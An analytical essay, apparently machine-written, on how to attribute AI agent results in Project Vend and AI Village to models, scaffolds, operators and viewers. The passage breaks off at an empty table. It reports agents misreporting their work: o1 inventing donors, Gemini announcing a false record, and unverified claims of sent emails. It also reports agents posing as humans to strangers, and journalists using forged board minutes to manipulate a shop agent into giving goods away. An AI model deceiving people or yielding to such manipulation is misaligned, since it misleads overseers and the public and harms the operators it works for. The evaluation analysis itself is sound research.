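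Tests on coding tasks suggest that these combined effects are real. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* reports that six leading models scored within 4.9 percentage points of each other on the same scaffold, while changing the scaffold moved a single model's score by 9.5 points. *What Does a Harness Buy?* reports that the better of two scaffolds for one model can be the worse one for another. For this reason, *MedicalHarness* (2026), a study of agents on medical tasks, divides differences in scores into four parts: the model, the scaffold, the interaction between them, and the variation between repeated runs. Its tests keep the tasks and the time limit the same for every scaffold, but a shop can't keep its customers the same in this way.

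Anthropic lists forcing Claudius to follow procedures among its most effective changes. That is plausible, since a rule to check the cost before quoting a price addresses the main cause of the early losses. The Decoder argues in a subheading that structure drives profitability more than raw intelligence. Project Vend can't show which mattered more, because Claudius received the stricter procedures and the smarter models in the same period.

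### The same agents with new customers

Anthropic suspected that its employees had lost interest in tricking Claudius, so in November 2025 it lent the agents to a newsroom. Joanna Stern of The Wall Street Journal reports that her colleagues first used the older version, with Sonnet 3.7 and no chief executive. It was strict while only a few people could write to it. Then nearly 70 journalists joined. One of them persuaded it over more than 140 messages that it was a Soviet vending machine, and it declared a free-for-all. Another told it that it was breaking a fake company rule about disclosing someone's identity in the chat and demanded that it stop charging for goods. All prices fell to zero. Claudius also approved purchases of a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, and ended up more than $1,000 in the red.

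After a week the newsroom got the newer version, with Sonnet 4.5 and Seymour Cash. It refused discounts for a while. Then the journalist behind the Soviet story produced a forged company document and fake minutes of a board meeting that suspended Cash's authority. Both agents accepted them, and everything was free again.

This comparison is cleaner than the one in Anthropic's office because the newsroom stayed the same. The newer version did better at first, and the journalists needed forged documents to defeat it. They had a week's practice by then, so the improvement may have been larger than it looks. The trial still can't show how much of the improvement came from the new model and how much from the chief executive, because both were introduced at the same time.

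Anthropic's own shops were making a profit every week that autumn, while the newsroom's business went bankrupt. The agents in both places were similar, so much of the difference must have come from the customers. Neither group of customers was typical. The journalists were trying to break the system, and the AI researchers had spent months with it and grown bored.

### Losses that people prevented

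A profit curve doesn't show losses that people prevented. Claudius and Cash were ready to agree to a contract that fixed the price of a large quantity of onions for January, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Claudius also began hiring an employee as a security officer at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage, and withdrew after a colleague objected.

During a vote on a name for the new chief executive, employees convinced Claudius that they had elected one of themselves, Mihir, to the job. Anthropic writes that the overseers had to wrest control back, while Lukas Petersson recalled in Latent Space that Mihir resigned the next day. The accounts differ on whether the operators ended the joke or Mihir, a customer, ended it himself.

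Anthropic says the agents "still needed a great deal of human support", both for physical work such as stocking shelves and for getting out of trouble with customers. It also thanks two people for sales advice. A fair summary of phase two is that agents and people together made a small shop profitable after many changes, and the agents did far more of the commercial work competently than Claudius had in the spring.

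### How the operators could have separated the causes

Operators can separate the effects of several changes by making them one at a time. Andon Labs could have added the stock list in one month and the chief executive in the next. This is slow, though, because weekly profits in a small shop vary so much. If profits typically swing by $60 a week and a change adds $30 a week, the operators would need about 32 weeks before the change and 32 weeks after it for the measured improvement to reach twice its standard error (the typical size of the random error in the estimate). Testing ten changes this way would take years, and new models would appear in the meantime.

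Operators could learn faster by measuring what each change is supposed to affect. The stock list, for example, should reduce the share of quotes below cost. In a shop that gives 50 quotes a week, two weeks of data before the change and two weeks after would be enough to detect a drop from 20% to 5%. Operators can also remove a change and put it back. If discounts had risen each time they removed Seymour Cash for two weeks, the evidence that Cash was holding discounts down would have been much stronger.

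Another option is to keep one shop unchanged. Suppose the improved shop goes from losing $100 a week to making $50, while an unchanged shop goes from losing $100 to losing $60 because its customers grow tired of asking for discounts. The first shop improved by $150, but $40 of that would probably have happened anyway, so the changes probably account for the other $110. This works only if both sets of customers would have changed in the same way. A new shop in London would have been a poor comparison for the one in San Francisco, because its customers were just discovering that tricking Claudius was fun.

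Operators can make some comparisons in a simulation, where customers don't lose interest over time. Andon Labs had already built one, Vending-Bench, which Backlund said uses the same simple scaffold for every model so that it tests the model. Running Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4.5 in it, each with the old tools and the new ones, would fill in all four cells of the table above. The results might not carry over fully to a real office, because simulated customers are unlikely to deceive the agent in the ways people can, such as by forging the minutes of a board meeting.

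The easiest remedy is to publish a dated list of changes beside the profit curve. Anthropic's chart already marks when Claudius got its customer records and when the new machines opened. A full list would add every model change, every edit to the instructions, the arrival of each agent, the purchase of the etcher and a monthly count of discount requests. Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 on 29 September 2025, and the unbroken run of profitable weeks began in October. With the full list, readers could check whether Claudius switched models just before the profits became steady, and what else changed that week.

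## Counting viewers' suggestions and help

Customers' jokes and ideas changed what Project Vend's shop sold. In AI Village's first season, a charity fundraiser in April and May 2025, the audience could reach the agents even more easily because anyone could write in their group chat. To judge how much the audience contributed, someone has to read those messages and work out which ones changed anything.

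### How the chat worked

Viewers' messages entered the agents' prompts the same way as the agents' messages to each other. The operators also sent the goal through the chat. In The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Village*, a podcast interview from summer 2025, Binksmith said that they sent it once, at the start, and did not repeat it in the standing instructions. When a viewer asked for a game of Wordle, the agent had to remember on its own that it was supposed to be raising money.

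The operators' messages had no special marker, although the agents came to remember that Binksmith and his colleague Zak could fix things. Anyone sorting the messages into categories therefore needs a list of the operators' usernames. For example, "Try a different website" counts as an intervention if Zak typed it, but as a suggestion if a viewer did.

Most messages came from regulars who wanted to help, but some viewers tried to distract or trick the agents. Tekofsky writes that the team had to moderate the chat "a little earlier than originally planned", but doesn't say when moderation began or what the moderators removed. Without those details, if pranks became rarer halfway through the season, readers couldn't tell whether the agents had become harder to fool or moderators had started deleting the pranks.

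The operators also steered the agents through the chat. The agents spent so much time on Google Docs and progress trackers that the team urged them to do something else. Binksmith once pointed out that they could write to each other in the chat. The agents agreed to ban Google Docs, but then began writing documents in LibreOffice on their own computers, where the other agents couldn't open them. In the second season, when the agents were planning a live event, they spent about 14 days looking for a venue, using a budget they had imagined. Binksmith suggested a park, they quickly chose one, and 23 people came. These messages belong in the operators' intervention log, but anyone counting the viewers' suggestions also needs that log, to avoid crediting the agents with ideas like the park.

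### Four steps for each suggestion

A coder can follow each suggestion through four steps and record how far it got.

| Step | Question | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Made | Did a viewer propose an action or supply information? | The message, with its time and sender |
| Read | Did the agent take in the message? | A reply about its content, or a note in the agent's memory |
| Acted on | Did the agent then do what the message proposed, or use the information? | Clicks, files and sent emails |
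| Traceable | Can an outsider point to a part of the result that came from it? | A picture, a product or a web page |

Each proposal in a viewer's message counts as one suggestion, so a message with two proposals gets two entries and one that only says "Good luck!" gets none. If a moderator blocked a message, its suggestions count as made but not as read by the agent.

Researchers can apply for most of the necessary records. AI Digest's *AI Village dataset* covers more than a year of the project and contains about 123,000 chat messages, the agents' saved memories, and 1.14 million computer turns with screenshots. It leaves out the exact prompts, which would show directly whether a message had reached an agent, so a coder usually has to infer this from other records. For example, AI Digest's agent profile *o1* reproduces a memory in which o1 noted that a viewer called ConvincingLark had offered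 to match donations. The note proves that o1 read the offer, but not that it acted on it.

### Coding real messages

The table applies the scheme to messages from the first season. The descriptions of those messages come from Tekofsky, Binksmith and AI Digest's machine-written summary, *Collaboratively choose a charity and raise as much money as you can*.

| Suggestion | Read | Acted on | Traceable |
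|---|---|---|---|
| Make a profile picture for the Twitter account | Yes | Yes | Yes, the picture |
| The email address you are using is invented | Unclear | Unclear | No |
| Play Wordle | Yes | Yes, o1 guessed "CRADH" | No |
| Build Arkanoid, a brick-breaking game | Yes | Yes | Not in the fundraiser |
| Plan a four-day trip to Warsaw | Unclear | Unclear | No |
| Open a page on OnlyFans, a site known for adult content | Yes | Yes, an attempt | No |
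| Accept a donation in cryptocurrency | Yes | The agent said it had sent an email | Unclear |

The profile picture is the only clear success in publicity. It is traceable because Binksmith credited the idea to a viewer within days, and anyone could see the result. It is unclear whether the picture brought in any donations.

The message about the email address was probably more useful, but it gets a worse score. Tekofsky attributes it to "a human", who could have been a viewer or an operator, and doesn't describe what the agent did next. Even if the agent dropped the email at once, the advice wouldn't be visible in the result, because it would only have stopped something. Coders should mark such messages as "prevented an error", or the scheme will give more credit to viewers who add things than to those who catch mistakes.

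The cryptocurrency entry needs checking for a different reason. Claude 3.7 Sonnet said on the last day that it had emailed the viewer who made the offer, but several agents had spent weeks typing subject lines into the recipient field. A coder should look in the outbox to confirm that the email was sent.

The evidence is complete for one viewer's suggestion about a mascot in the second season, which can be traced through all four steps. Claude Opus 4 kept failing to colour in a drawing of the mascot. According to AI Digest's *What's the story with kibo-chan?*, a viewer wrote at 11:53 that Opus was changing the border instead of the fill. At 11:56 Opus reported that it had found the fill tool and that the head was now cream.

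The scheme covers only messages, but viewers can also help without suggesting anything. AI Digest records that free pizzas appeared at the park event just as the agents were trying to work out how to order some. Such help needs its own list, with the time, the helper if known, and whether the agent had asked for it.

### Harmful suggestions and the net effect

A record of only the good ideas would make the audience look more helpful than it was. Coders should also include the Wordle game, the OnlyFans page and the viewer who got Claude 3.5 Sonnet to explore the connection between effective altruism (EA) and the video-game company EA Sports.

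Coders should record the sender's apparent intention separately from the suggestion's effect. In the second season, a viewer suggested that venues might be ignoring the agents' emails as spam because they were signed "Claude 3.7 Sonnet". The agents then gave themselves human names. OpenAI's o3 became Olivia Zhao, and the other agents started calling it Olivia in the chat. The advice was probably well meant, but it led the agents to present themselves to strangers as people, and they still didn't get a venue. A coder who looked only at the event would miss the harm to the people who received those emails.

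The third season was a contest between merchandise shops. The squirrel hoax that season was plainly mischief, but its effect is harder to judge. It led Gemini 2.5 Pro to design a T-shirt with a Japanese bear on it. Gemini's shop made four sales, and a viewer who enjoyed the joke may well have bought one of the bear shirts.

Subtracting the number of harmful suggestions from the number of helpful ones would not give the net effect, because a single message can matter more than all the others. AI Digest's *Create your own merch store* describes how Claude Opus 4 spent more than 75 minutes trying to use a "Create store" button that seemed broken. A viewer called paleink explained that the shop's name was too long. Opus then opened its shop and won the contest with 24 orders.

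Minutes of agent time gained or lost are a better measure of viewers' help than the number of messages, but the gains can only be estimated as a range. By suggesting a shorter name, paleink may have saved Opus almost no time, if Opus would have shortened it on its next attempt anyway, or its whole contest, if Opus would never have thought of it.

### Why the codes are uncertain

An agent that follows a viewer's suggestion might have done the same thing anyway. When Gemini failed to draw the mascot with two image tools, a viewer suggested ChatGPT, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet used it successfully. But Sonnet had already made the Twitter picture with ChatGPT in April, so it might have thought of this itself. The best check is to look at what the agent was planning just before the message arrived. According to AI Digest's *I'm Gemini. I sold T-shirts. It was weirder than I expected* (Gemini's own account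 of the contest, corrected by a human editor), Gemini was planning a design of a neural network blooming like a flower at 18:32. By 18:58, after the false market news, it was drawing a bear. It is hard to believe it would have switched to bears without the viewers.

One message can also prompt many later acts. Even if the agents signed dozens of emails with their new names, that was still one suggestion and should have one entry, with the later acts listed under it. Some of those links will be invisible. For example, an agent that shortens its notes may keep "use ChatGPT for images" but drop that a viewer recommended it.

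An agent's own explanation doesn't settle much. Gemini blamed its slow start on a bug in Firefox's password manager, but according to the editor's note, the password manager wasn't at fault. When Binksmith asked o1 about its major donors, it invented three philanthropists and a family foundation. The agents are also polite to viewers, whatever they think of them. Binksmith said they rarely dismissed anyone in the chat, yet Opus kept a list in its memory of which viewers were helpful and which it shouldn't trust. So a reply like "Great idea, I'll do that!" is evidence that an agent read a suggestion, but very little evidence that it acted on it.

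Machine-written summaries can't replace the records either. According to the summary of the merchandise contest, Gemini never listed a product, but the operators counted four orders in its shop.

### Having two people code a sample

Two careful coders can look at the same events and disagree about whether an agent acted on a viewer's suggestion. The editor of Gemini's account wrote that Gemini was the only agent to follow through on selling products inspired by the hoax, but according to the contest summary, Claude 3.7 Sonnet created an "AI Village Squirrel Squad" shirt. Both can be right if Sonnet designed the shirt but never put it on sale. In that case, a coder who counts a design would mark the suggestion as acted on, and one who requires a product on sale would not.

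Operators can measure how common such disagreements are by having two people code the same sample separately, ideally including someone from outside the team. In this invented example, the coders decide whether an agent acted on each of 50 suggestions.

| Invented figures | Coder B: acted on | Coder B: not acted on |
|---|---|---|
| **Coder A: acted on** | 18 | 7 |
| **Coder A: not acted on** | 3 | 22 |

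They agree on 40 of the 50, or 80%. Some of that agreement is luck. Coder A said "acted on" for 50% of the suggestions and Coder B for 42%, so if both had answered at random at those rates, they would have agreed 50% of the time (0.50 × 0.42 + 0.50 × 0.58). A common measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The coders' agreement, corrected for chance, is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. They should then discuss the ten disputed cases, tighten the definition and try again on new messages.

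The correction matters most for the last step, because few suggestions are traceable. Suppose each coder marks two of the 50 suggestions as traceable, but they choose different ones. They agree on 46 of the 50 (92%), but kappa is slightly below zero because they don't agree on any traceable suggestion.

A random sample can estimate how often agents follow suggestions, but it will probably miss the few that mattered most. If viewers made 5,000 suggestions, a sample of 50 would have a 1% chance of including paleink's. Coders should therefore also take each main result, such as the opening of a shop, and search earlier messages for any that led to it.

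### Closing the chat

Operators can avoid most of this work by keeping viewers out. AI Digest switched to agent-only chat partway through the merchandise contest to see what strategies the agents would adopt without advice. Binksmith says viewers could write to the agents until August 2025, so the operators probably reopened the chat between goals. He adds that the earliest agents needed the help but later ones could manage without it.

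The date the chat closed affects who gets credit for the merchandise sales. Tekofsky lists them among the things agents achieved with the chat closed. But before it closed, viewers had solved CAPTCHAs (tests meant to keep bots out) for two of the agents, and paleink had got Opus's shop open. Opus earned $126 of the $255 total profit.

Closing the chat also moved some of the work to the operators. Gemini treated its computer as broken for much of the contest. It emailed the help desk and ignored the reply. Two administrators, Zak and Larissa, later found that Gemini was misclicking and restarted its computer. Larissa was apparently the volunteer who had read the agents' story aloud in the park a month earlier, so a record of people's roles needs dates as well as names.

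The agents also lost a source of complaints. Viewers pointed out that most of the T-shirts came in only one size 22 minutes after the operators reopened the chat on 16 July, according to AI Digest's *Holiday*. One customer had bought an extra-small shirt that didn't fit because there was no other size. If the chat had been open, someone might have mentioned this during the contest. Viewers who can't take part may also stop watching, which Tekofsky considers one reason the 2026 fundraiser raised less.

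### Letting viewers talk without giving hints

A milder remedy is to let viewers talk to the agents but not steer them. AI Village came closest to this in that July holiday, when Binksmith told the agents they didn't need to follow viewers' suggestions but didn't ask viewers to stop making them. The agents still took advice. They played a role-playing game that a viewer proposed. Paleink discovered that Gemini couldn't continue because it was pricing shirts below what they cost to make. Someone the summary calls both "Zak" and "Zaki", who may have been the operator, coached Opus through its price list.

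A stricter version would need a rule about what counts as a hint from viewers. It could adapt Zhang's standard for his own interventions in *Gemini Plays Pokemon*, which ruled out walkthroughs and directions for a particular area. The adapted rule would forbid "your shop's name is too long" but might allow "perhaps the button isn't broken". The second message could be more valuable to an agent that blames every misclick on a bug. Moderators would have to decide hundreds of such cases while the agents waited, and their decisions would also be interventions.

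The Pokémon streams use a simpler arrangement, in which viewers chat with each other and the agent never sees the chat. Viewers still have each other's company but can't give the agent hints directly, although a developer who reads the chat can still pick up ideas for the next repair. Unlike AI Village's open chat, this arrangement provides no test of whether an agent can tell good advice from bad when strangers offer both.

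## Finding out where the money came from

After AI Village closed its chat, viewers could no longer use it to advise the agents, but they could still donate. An agent can write an appeal and set up a donation page, but a person still has to decide to give. That person may have come across the appeal, watched the agents for weeks or heard about them from an organiser. The first of AI Village's two charity fundraisers raised nearly four times as much as the second, although the second had far more capable models. To explain the gap, one has to know who the donors were.

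### The two totals

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Raised | $1,481 for Helen Keller International and $503 for the Malaria Consortium | $510 for Doctors Without Borders |
| Gifts | 26 | 17 |
| Models | Four at a time, seven in all | Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro; Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6 joined late |
| Running time | 60 to 66 hours | About 68 hours (an estimate) |
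| Chat | Open to viewers | Agents only |
| Contacting strangers | Allowed | Only with the operators' approval |

Tekofsky writes that the organisers wanted to give the newest models a similar number of hours in 2026. The estimate of 68 hours assumes four hours every weekday from 2 April, when the appeal opened, to 24 April, the last day mentioned in AI Digest's account.

The donation platforms confirm the totals almost to the dollar. On JustGiving, *Claude's fundraiser for Helen Keller International* shows $1,481.00 and *Claude's fundraiser for Malaria Consortium* shows $502.26. For 2026, the Every.org page *Doctors Without Borders/Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF)* lists $505 from 16 supporters, $5 and one donor fewer than AI Digest reported. The agents also counted gifts made through DonorDrive, the charity's own donation system, so a single $5 gift there probably explains the difference.

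The agents' own reports are less reliable. In April 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro's account, gemini-3-1-pro, announced in *VICTORY! We Beat the $232 Benchmark for MSF!* that $235 had beaten the previous year's result. The figure to beat was actually $1,984. The agents had taken $232 from another agent's page, and checking the two JustGiving pages would have exposed the mistake. AI Village's *We hit $205 raised!*, posted the same week, correctly gave the total on each platform, with links for checking it, but called the fundraiser the agents' "first major project".

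GPT-5.4 was more careful. It rechecked the donation platforms before every claim, according to AI Digest's *GPT-5.4*. In a later project to get its art onto people's walls, it counted only pictures that people had hung, not those they meant to hang. Similarly, a fundraising total should include promised money, such as the matching donations and cryptocurrency that viewers offered in 2025, only if it arrived.

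### Sorting gifts by route

Tekofsky attributes the gap to viewers, whom she describes as the main source of donations in 2025, being less excited to follow along in 2026. This is plausible because viewers were offering money in the chat. But when a reader asked in 2025 how much of the money came from people who found the bots funny, the organisers replied that they hadn't asked donors why they gave. Her explanation is therefore an informed impression, and she gives no count to support it.

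To get a count instead of an impression, someone would have to sort the gifts by how each donor reached the donation page. Public information is enough to sort a few of the 2026 gifts.

| Route | Who belongs here | 2026 gifts that can be placed |
|---|---|---|
| Viewers | People who already followed or helped the project | 1 |
| Organisers' contacts | Friends, colleagues and funders of the operators | 0 |
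| Agents' outreach | People who came because of an agent's message, post or video | 1 |
| Unknown | Everyone else | 15 |

The viewer is a GitHub user called AliKelDev. AI Digest reports that AliKelDev knew the agents before donating, having verified Gemini's account on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The gift from outreach came from another Claude agent and Evan, the human it works for. In their message on the fundraising page, *AI Village Turns 1* (2026), they explain that they had talked with the AI Village agents during an earlier goal, which involved contacting agents outside the project. Gemini had asked agents to "tell your human to donate", but Evan and the agent credit the earlier conversations.

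Three more donors left warm messages on the page. One thanked the agents for their work and attached a poem. Either a devoted viewer or someone who had only just read about the agents could have written messages like these, so the gifts belong under "unknown".

The zero for organisers' contacts means only that nobody has identified any. A list of donors doesn't show which of them are friends of the operators, and some people close to the project are generous. *My pitch for the AI Village* reports its writer's decision in 2025 to give $100,000 towards running the project, which the writer had helped to think up. That was about 50 times what the agents had raised for charity. Ten people from the same circle giving $50 each would account for nearly the whole 2026 total. The operators could check the list for people they know and publish the number without naming anyone.

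Some donors fit two routes, such as a regular viewer who gives only after seeing an agent's video. It is best to record both how the donor first heard of the project and what they saw just before giving. Both matter for the Malaria Consortium page, which the agents created for supporters in the European Union who couldn't donate to the first page because of cross-border restrictions. Those supporters presumably already wanted to give, but without the second page, some of that $502.26 might never have reached a charity.

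### Data that would settle it

The easiest evidence to collect is a referral link, a web address with a tag showing where the visitor came from. The agents could have used one tag for posts on Twitter, another for the developers' site Dev.to and a third for emails. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2026) announced the appeal on a forum for effective altruists with the same untagged donation link that Gemini used on Dev.to, so the link doesn't show which post a donor had read.

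A question on the donation form would also help, such as "Had you heard of AI Village before today?" Some donors would skip it, but ten answers would have covered more than half of the gifts in 2026.

The third kind of evidence is the date of each gift, compared with the dates of the agents' posts. On the last day of a 2025 fundraiser, the agents published an appeal on the effective altruists' forum, *Last Chance to Make a Difference!*, in which they reported a total so far of $1,984. The final total was the same, so the appeal brought in nothing. A gift that follows a post is weaker evidence, because the donor may never have seen the post.

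The organisers have not published a breakdown of donations by referral or any donors' answers, and the best dated evidence is the series of running totals that the agents posted. An outsider might get better dates from the public file where the agents kept the current total. If they updated it after each gift, its earlier versions would show roughly when each one arrived. Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"*, used data from the project's replay page to reconstruct, minute by minute, how an agent had found a stranger's address and emailed him. The same method could show what the agents were doing in the hour before each donation.

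### What an hour of the agents' work raised

A reader of the 2025 results calculated that each agent had raised $8.27 an hour, which is $1,984 divided by 240 agent-hours (four agents working two hours a day for 30 days). The 30-day figure comes from Tekofsky's recap, but AI Digest's page for the same goal covers 66 hours over 38 days.

| How the hours are counted | Agent-hours | Raised per agent-hour |
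|---|---|---|
| 30 days × 2 hours × 4 agents | 240 | $8.27 |
| 66 hours × 4 agents | 264 | $7.52 |
| 38 days × 2 hours × 4 agents | 304 | $6.53 |
| "66 agent hours", taken literally | 66 | $30.06 |

The last row is misleading because AI Digest labels the 66 hours "agent hours", but they are hours during which the whole village was running. This is clear from AI Digest's list of past goals, which gives 15 "agent hours" for a five-day week at three hours a day, when several agents were working at once. The second row is probably the most accurate, since it uses the recorded running time and counts every agent, but it includes the days when GPT-4o had put itself to sleep.

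The number of agents fundraising in 2026 is also uncertain. Gemini's posts describe a campaign by 12 agents, but AI Digest's account shows that from mid-April many of them were in another chat room playing a role-playing game. The campaign raised $1.88 per agent-hour if four agents worked on it for 68 hours, or $0.63 if all 12 did.

These rates exclude costs. The organisers put computing and infrastructure at about $3,700 a month in 2025. Subtracting that from $1,984 leaves a loss of $1,716, or $7.15 for each of the 240 agent-hours. Three staff also maintained the project. If they had spent a combined 40 hours on the fundraiser, at $80 an hour, the loss would rise to $4,916, or $20.48 per agent-hour.

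The charities still got their money, because the organisers paid the costs separately. The organisers said they wanted to see how well agents could do the task, and they never claimed that this was an efficient way to raise funds. But a charity that read "$8.27 an hour" and set up its own agents on the same terms would have lost money.

### How few gifts the total rests on

The agents' running totals for 2026 come from several posts. Gemini 3.1 Pro (bot) (2026) posted the first two on the effective altruists' forum. Most of the others appeared on Dev.to, including those in *We Need ~$2,000 to Beat Last Year's AI Village Record!* (gemini-3-1-pro, 2026) and *New YouTube Video* (gemini-3-1-pro, 2026).

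| Date | Total | Donors | Added since the previous count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April | $65 | 2 | |
| 7 April | $115 | 3 | $50 from 1 |
| 9 April | $205 | 5 | $90 from 2 |
| 10 April | $235 | 6 | $30 from 1 |
| 14 April or soon after | $320 | 12 | $85 from 6 |
| Later in April | $350 | 14 | $30 from 2 |
| End | $510 | 17 | $160 from 3 |

The first five gifts and the last three make up $365, or 72% of the total. The nine in between average about $16. Without the last three donors, the agents would have raised $350, and one more donor giving $500 would have nearly doubled the result. A total that depends this much on a few people is a poor measure of the agents' skill.

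The agents first announced a deadline of 2pm on Friday 10 April. At that point, the latest count they had posted was $235. The campaign continued for about two more weeks, and more than half of the money probably arrived in that time. Anyone comparing fundraisers should check who decided when each one would end, and whether they decided before seeing the total.

The 2025 fundraiser received 26 gifts averaging $76, and the 2026 fundraiser received 17 averaging $30, so the number of gifts fell by about a third and the average gift by 61%. The smaller gifts account for most of the gap in money raised, and how much a donor can spare has little to do with how well an agent writes. Chance could easily explain the fall in the number of gifts. If both fundraisers had attracted donors at the same underlying rate, and the donors had decided independently, a split at least as uneven as 26 to 17 would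 occur more than one time in five.

### The claim of full autonomy

Tekofsky writes that the 2026 fundraiser tested the agents with "full autonomy", because viewers could no longer advise them in the chat. The agents went further. AI Village's *How 12 AI Agents Collaborated to Raise $205 for Doctors Without Borders* describes them as working "entirely on our own". AI Digest's page for the goal has the more cautious "almost entirely autonomously", which fits the record best. Besides choosing the goal, people intervened in at least these ways:

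| Who | What they did | Likely effect on the total |
|---|---|---|
| Binksmith | Banned unsolicited outreach to humans | Lower |
| Binksmith | Corrected the $232 benchmark, which gave the agents a new target of over $2,000 | Higher |
| Binksmith | Introduced a tool for requesting approval, which lost all of the first day's requests | Unclear |
| Tekofsky | Repaired the tool the next day and urged the agents to "apply all your creativity" | Higher |
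| Minuteandone, a viewer | Supplied information and ideas, and reported faults | Higher |

The ban on unsolicited outreach probably mattered most. It began after Claude Opus 4.5, pursuing the goal "Do random acts of kindness", sent a thank-you email to Rob Pike, a well-known programmer, on Christmas Day 2025. Pike was furious. As Willison reports, the operators then told the agents to stop sending unsolicited emails. During the fundraiser, Binksmith extended the ban to posting on websites that hadn't shown an interest. *$205 Raised for Doctors Without Borders* (gemini-3-1-pro, 2026) reports that the agent therefore cancelled its plans for IndieHackers, a forum for entrepreneurs, and treated Hacker News and the effective altruists' forum as off limits. When the total had reached $320, several requests were still unanswered, according to *$320 Raised for MSF! An Update from the AI Village*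 (gemini-3-1-pro, 2026). The 2025 agents could write to anyone. One of them, o1, tried to send a press release to a Swiss newspaper, and only its trouble with Gmail prevented it.

The ban was reasonable, because strangers hadn't agreed to take part in the experiment. But it means the 2026 total measures what the agents could raise while the operators controlled access to most potential donors.

The goal page also mentions Minuteandone in connection with the agents' YouTube channel, but this viewer only told GPT-5.4 that it could make a channel, which it had assumed it couldn't. The agents did the work themselves. GPT-5.4 then published the campaign there, and Tekofsky credits Claude Opus with making the promotional video.

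The viewer Minuteandone also noticed that links under a video were cut off, suggested building a game, and objected that an automatic generator of thank-you letters was misleading because the letters didn't come from the agents. According to AI Digest's machine-written account, the agents fixed things each time. The account doesn't specify where Minuteandone posted, but the chat was closed to viewers, so the advice must have reached the agents some other way.

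The channel's earnings are harder to determine. When Gemini announced a new video on the channel, the total was $350 from 14 donors, and three gifts totaling $160 followed. Gemini also offered code reviews in return for donations in the same post, so even if all three donors came from that post, the video might not have prompted their gifts.

### Why the lower total doesn't show worse fundraisers

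The 2026 agents had a smaller and less excited audience, were banned from contacting strangers, and were raising money for a different charity. Tekofsky adds that the novelty had worn off, since many people now use agents at work. Each of these differences could have lowered the total even if the newer agents were better at every part of the job.

Suppose that viewers gave 85% of the money in 2025 and 40% in 2026 (invented shares). The 2026 agents would then have raised slightly more than the 2025 agents from people who weren't already following them ($306 compared with $298), even though they raised only about a quarter as much overall.

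Tekofsky is too confident when she answers "Obviously not!" to whether the 2025 models were better fundraisers. The websites, video and quiz she points to show that the newer agents could produce more. But a fundraiser also has to find people who might give, and here the newer agents made some poor choices. They promoted the appeal mostly to other AIs. On ClawPrint, a small blogging platform for agents, Claude Opus wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments. The ban pushed the agents towards sites like this, but it didn't require them to keep commenting where almost nobody could donate.

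Twitter follower counts are another hint, with the same problem as the donations. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained hundreds of followers in 2025, while GPT-5.4 barely reached ten. However, many of the 2025 followers may have been viewers who already knew the project from its open chat.

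## Testing what the help was worth and dividing the credit

Nobody can rerun the 2026 fundraiser with its chat open to viewers, so the effect of closing the chat will remain a matter of opinion. Operators can test other kinds of help more easily by running an agent with and without the help and comparing the results.

### Why a count doesn't give the effect

A log that only counts messages would make AI Village's automated reminders look far more important than the viewer's remark that got Claude Opus 4's shop open.

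The value of a correction depends on what the agent was about to do. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) studied the mistakes of AI agents in simulated customer service. It separated actions that change something, such as cancelling an order, from actions that only look something up. Each additional mistake in an action that changes something cut the odds of success by up to 92% in airline tasks and up to 96% in retail tasks. A 92% cut would take an agent from odds of 4 to 1 (an 80% chance of success) down to about a 24% chance. Mistakes in looking things up had little or no effect. An operator who corrects ten searches may therefore have contributed less than one who stops a single wrong order.

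Comparing runs in which operators stepped in with runs in which they didn't gives a misleading measure of what their help was worth, because operators usually step in when things are going badly. Suppose an agent working without help succeeds at 90% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones, and help raises its success rate on hard tasks to 50%. If the operators help with every hard task and none of the easy ones, the success rate in the log will be 50% with help and 90% without. The help will look harmful, although it raised the success rate on hard tasks by 30 percentage points.

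### Finding the least help that is enough

The assisted evaluation proposed by Feng and colleagues starts with no help and adds more until the agent succeeds. The testers first choose a set of tasks and a pass mark. In the first round the agent works alone, and if it reaches the pass mark, it is rated level 5. If it fails, it tries again with a standby user who acts only as an approver. In later rounds the user gives feedback, then shares the work, and finally directs it. The agent's level is the one at which it first reaches the pass mark.

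A shop agent might face 20 tasks, such as answering a complaint or reordering stock, with a pass mark of 16. If it completes 11 alone, 13 with approvals and 17 with feedback, it is a level 3 agent for this kind of work. Running every round is expensive, so Feng and colleagues suggest starting at the level the testers expect. If the agent passes, the testers repeat the test with less help, and if it fails, they repeat it with more.

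The result can correct a misleading impression left by a simple pass or fail, which may make an agent that can't earn money alone look much less capable than one that can. Feng and colleagues point out that the two agents pose similar risks in practice if the first needs only a person to click "approve".

Their proposal is a sketch, and it has a statistical weakness. An agent that completes 75% of tasks on average will complete at least 16 out of 20 about 41% of the time. If it gets three rounds, its chance of passing at least one is about 80%, even if the help was useless. The testers would then credit the help for a pass that was due to luck. They can avoid this by running every level several times, and by wiping the agent's memory between rounds so that it doesn't learn the tasks.

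An agent may also not know that it needs help. Luna never asked anyone about its employee's late arrivals, so a standby user who only answered requests would have done nothing while Luna failed.

An assisted evaluation also tests several pieces of help together. If an agent passes once a user starts giving feedback, the testers know that the feedback was enough, but not which piece of it mattered.

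### Changing one form of help at a time

Testers can find out what one form of help is worth by giving the agent the same task twice and changing only that help. The replays of the dismissal at Andon Market could have tested the operators' wording this way, and replays from a saved game could test a Pokémon pathfinder.

Jin, Du and colleagues (2026) made such comparisons in *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?* They collected more than 700,000 runs on 1,872 tasks from nine benchmarks, including reading comprehension, spreadsheet editing and following office procedures. Each comparison changed either the model, the scaffold, the limits on time and text, or the "skill" (a set of written instructions added to the prompt), and kept everything else the same, including the task.

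The scaffold had four levels. The minimal one gave the agent only the task's own prompt. The next added a standard format for answers or actions. The third also reported errors back to the agent and allowed up to three retries, and the fourth added one chance to revise the work. The table shows how many points three skills added to the score of Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, at each level.

| Skill and task | Minimal | Standard format | Error reports | Revision |
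|---|---|---|---|---|
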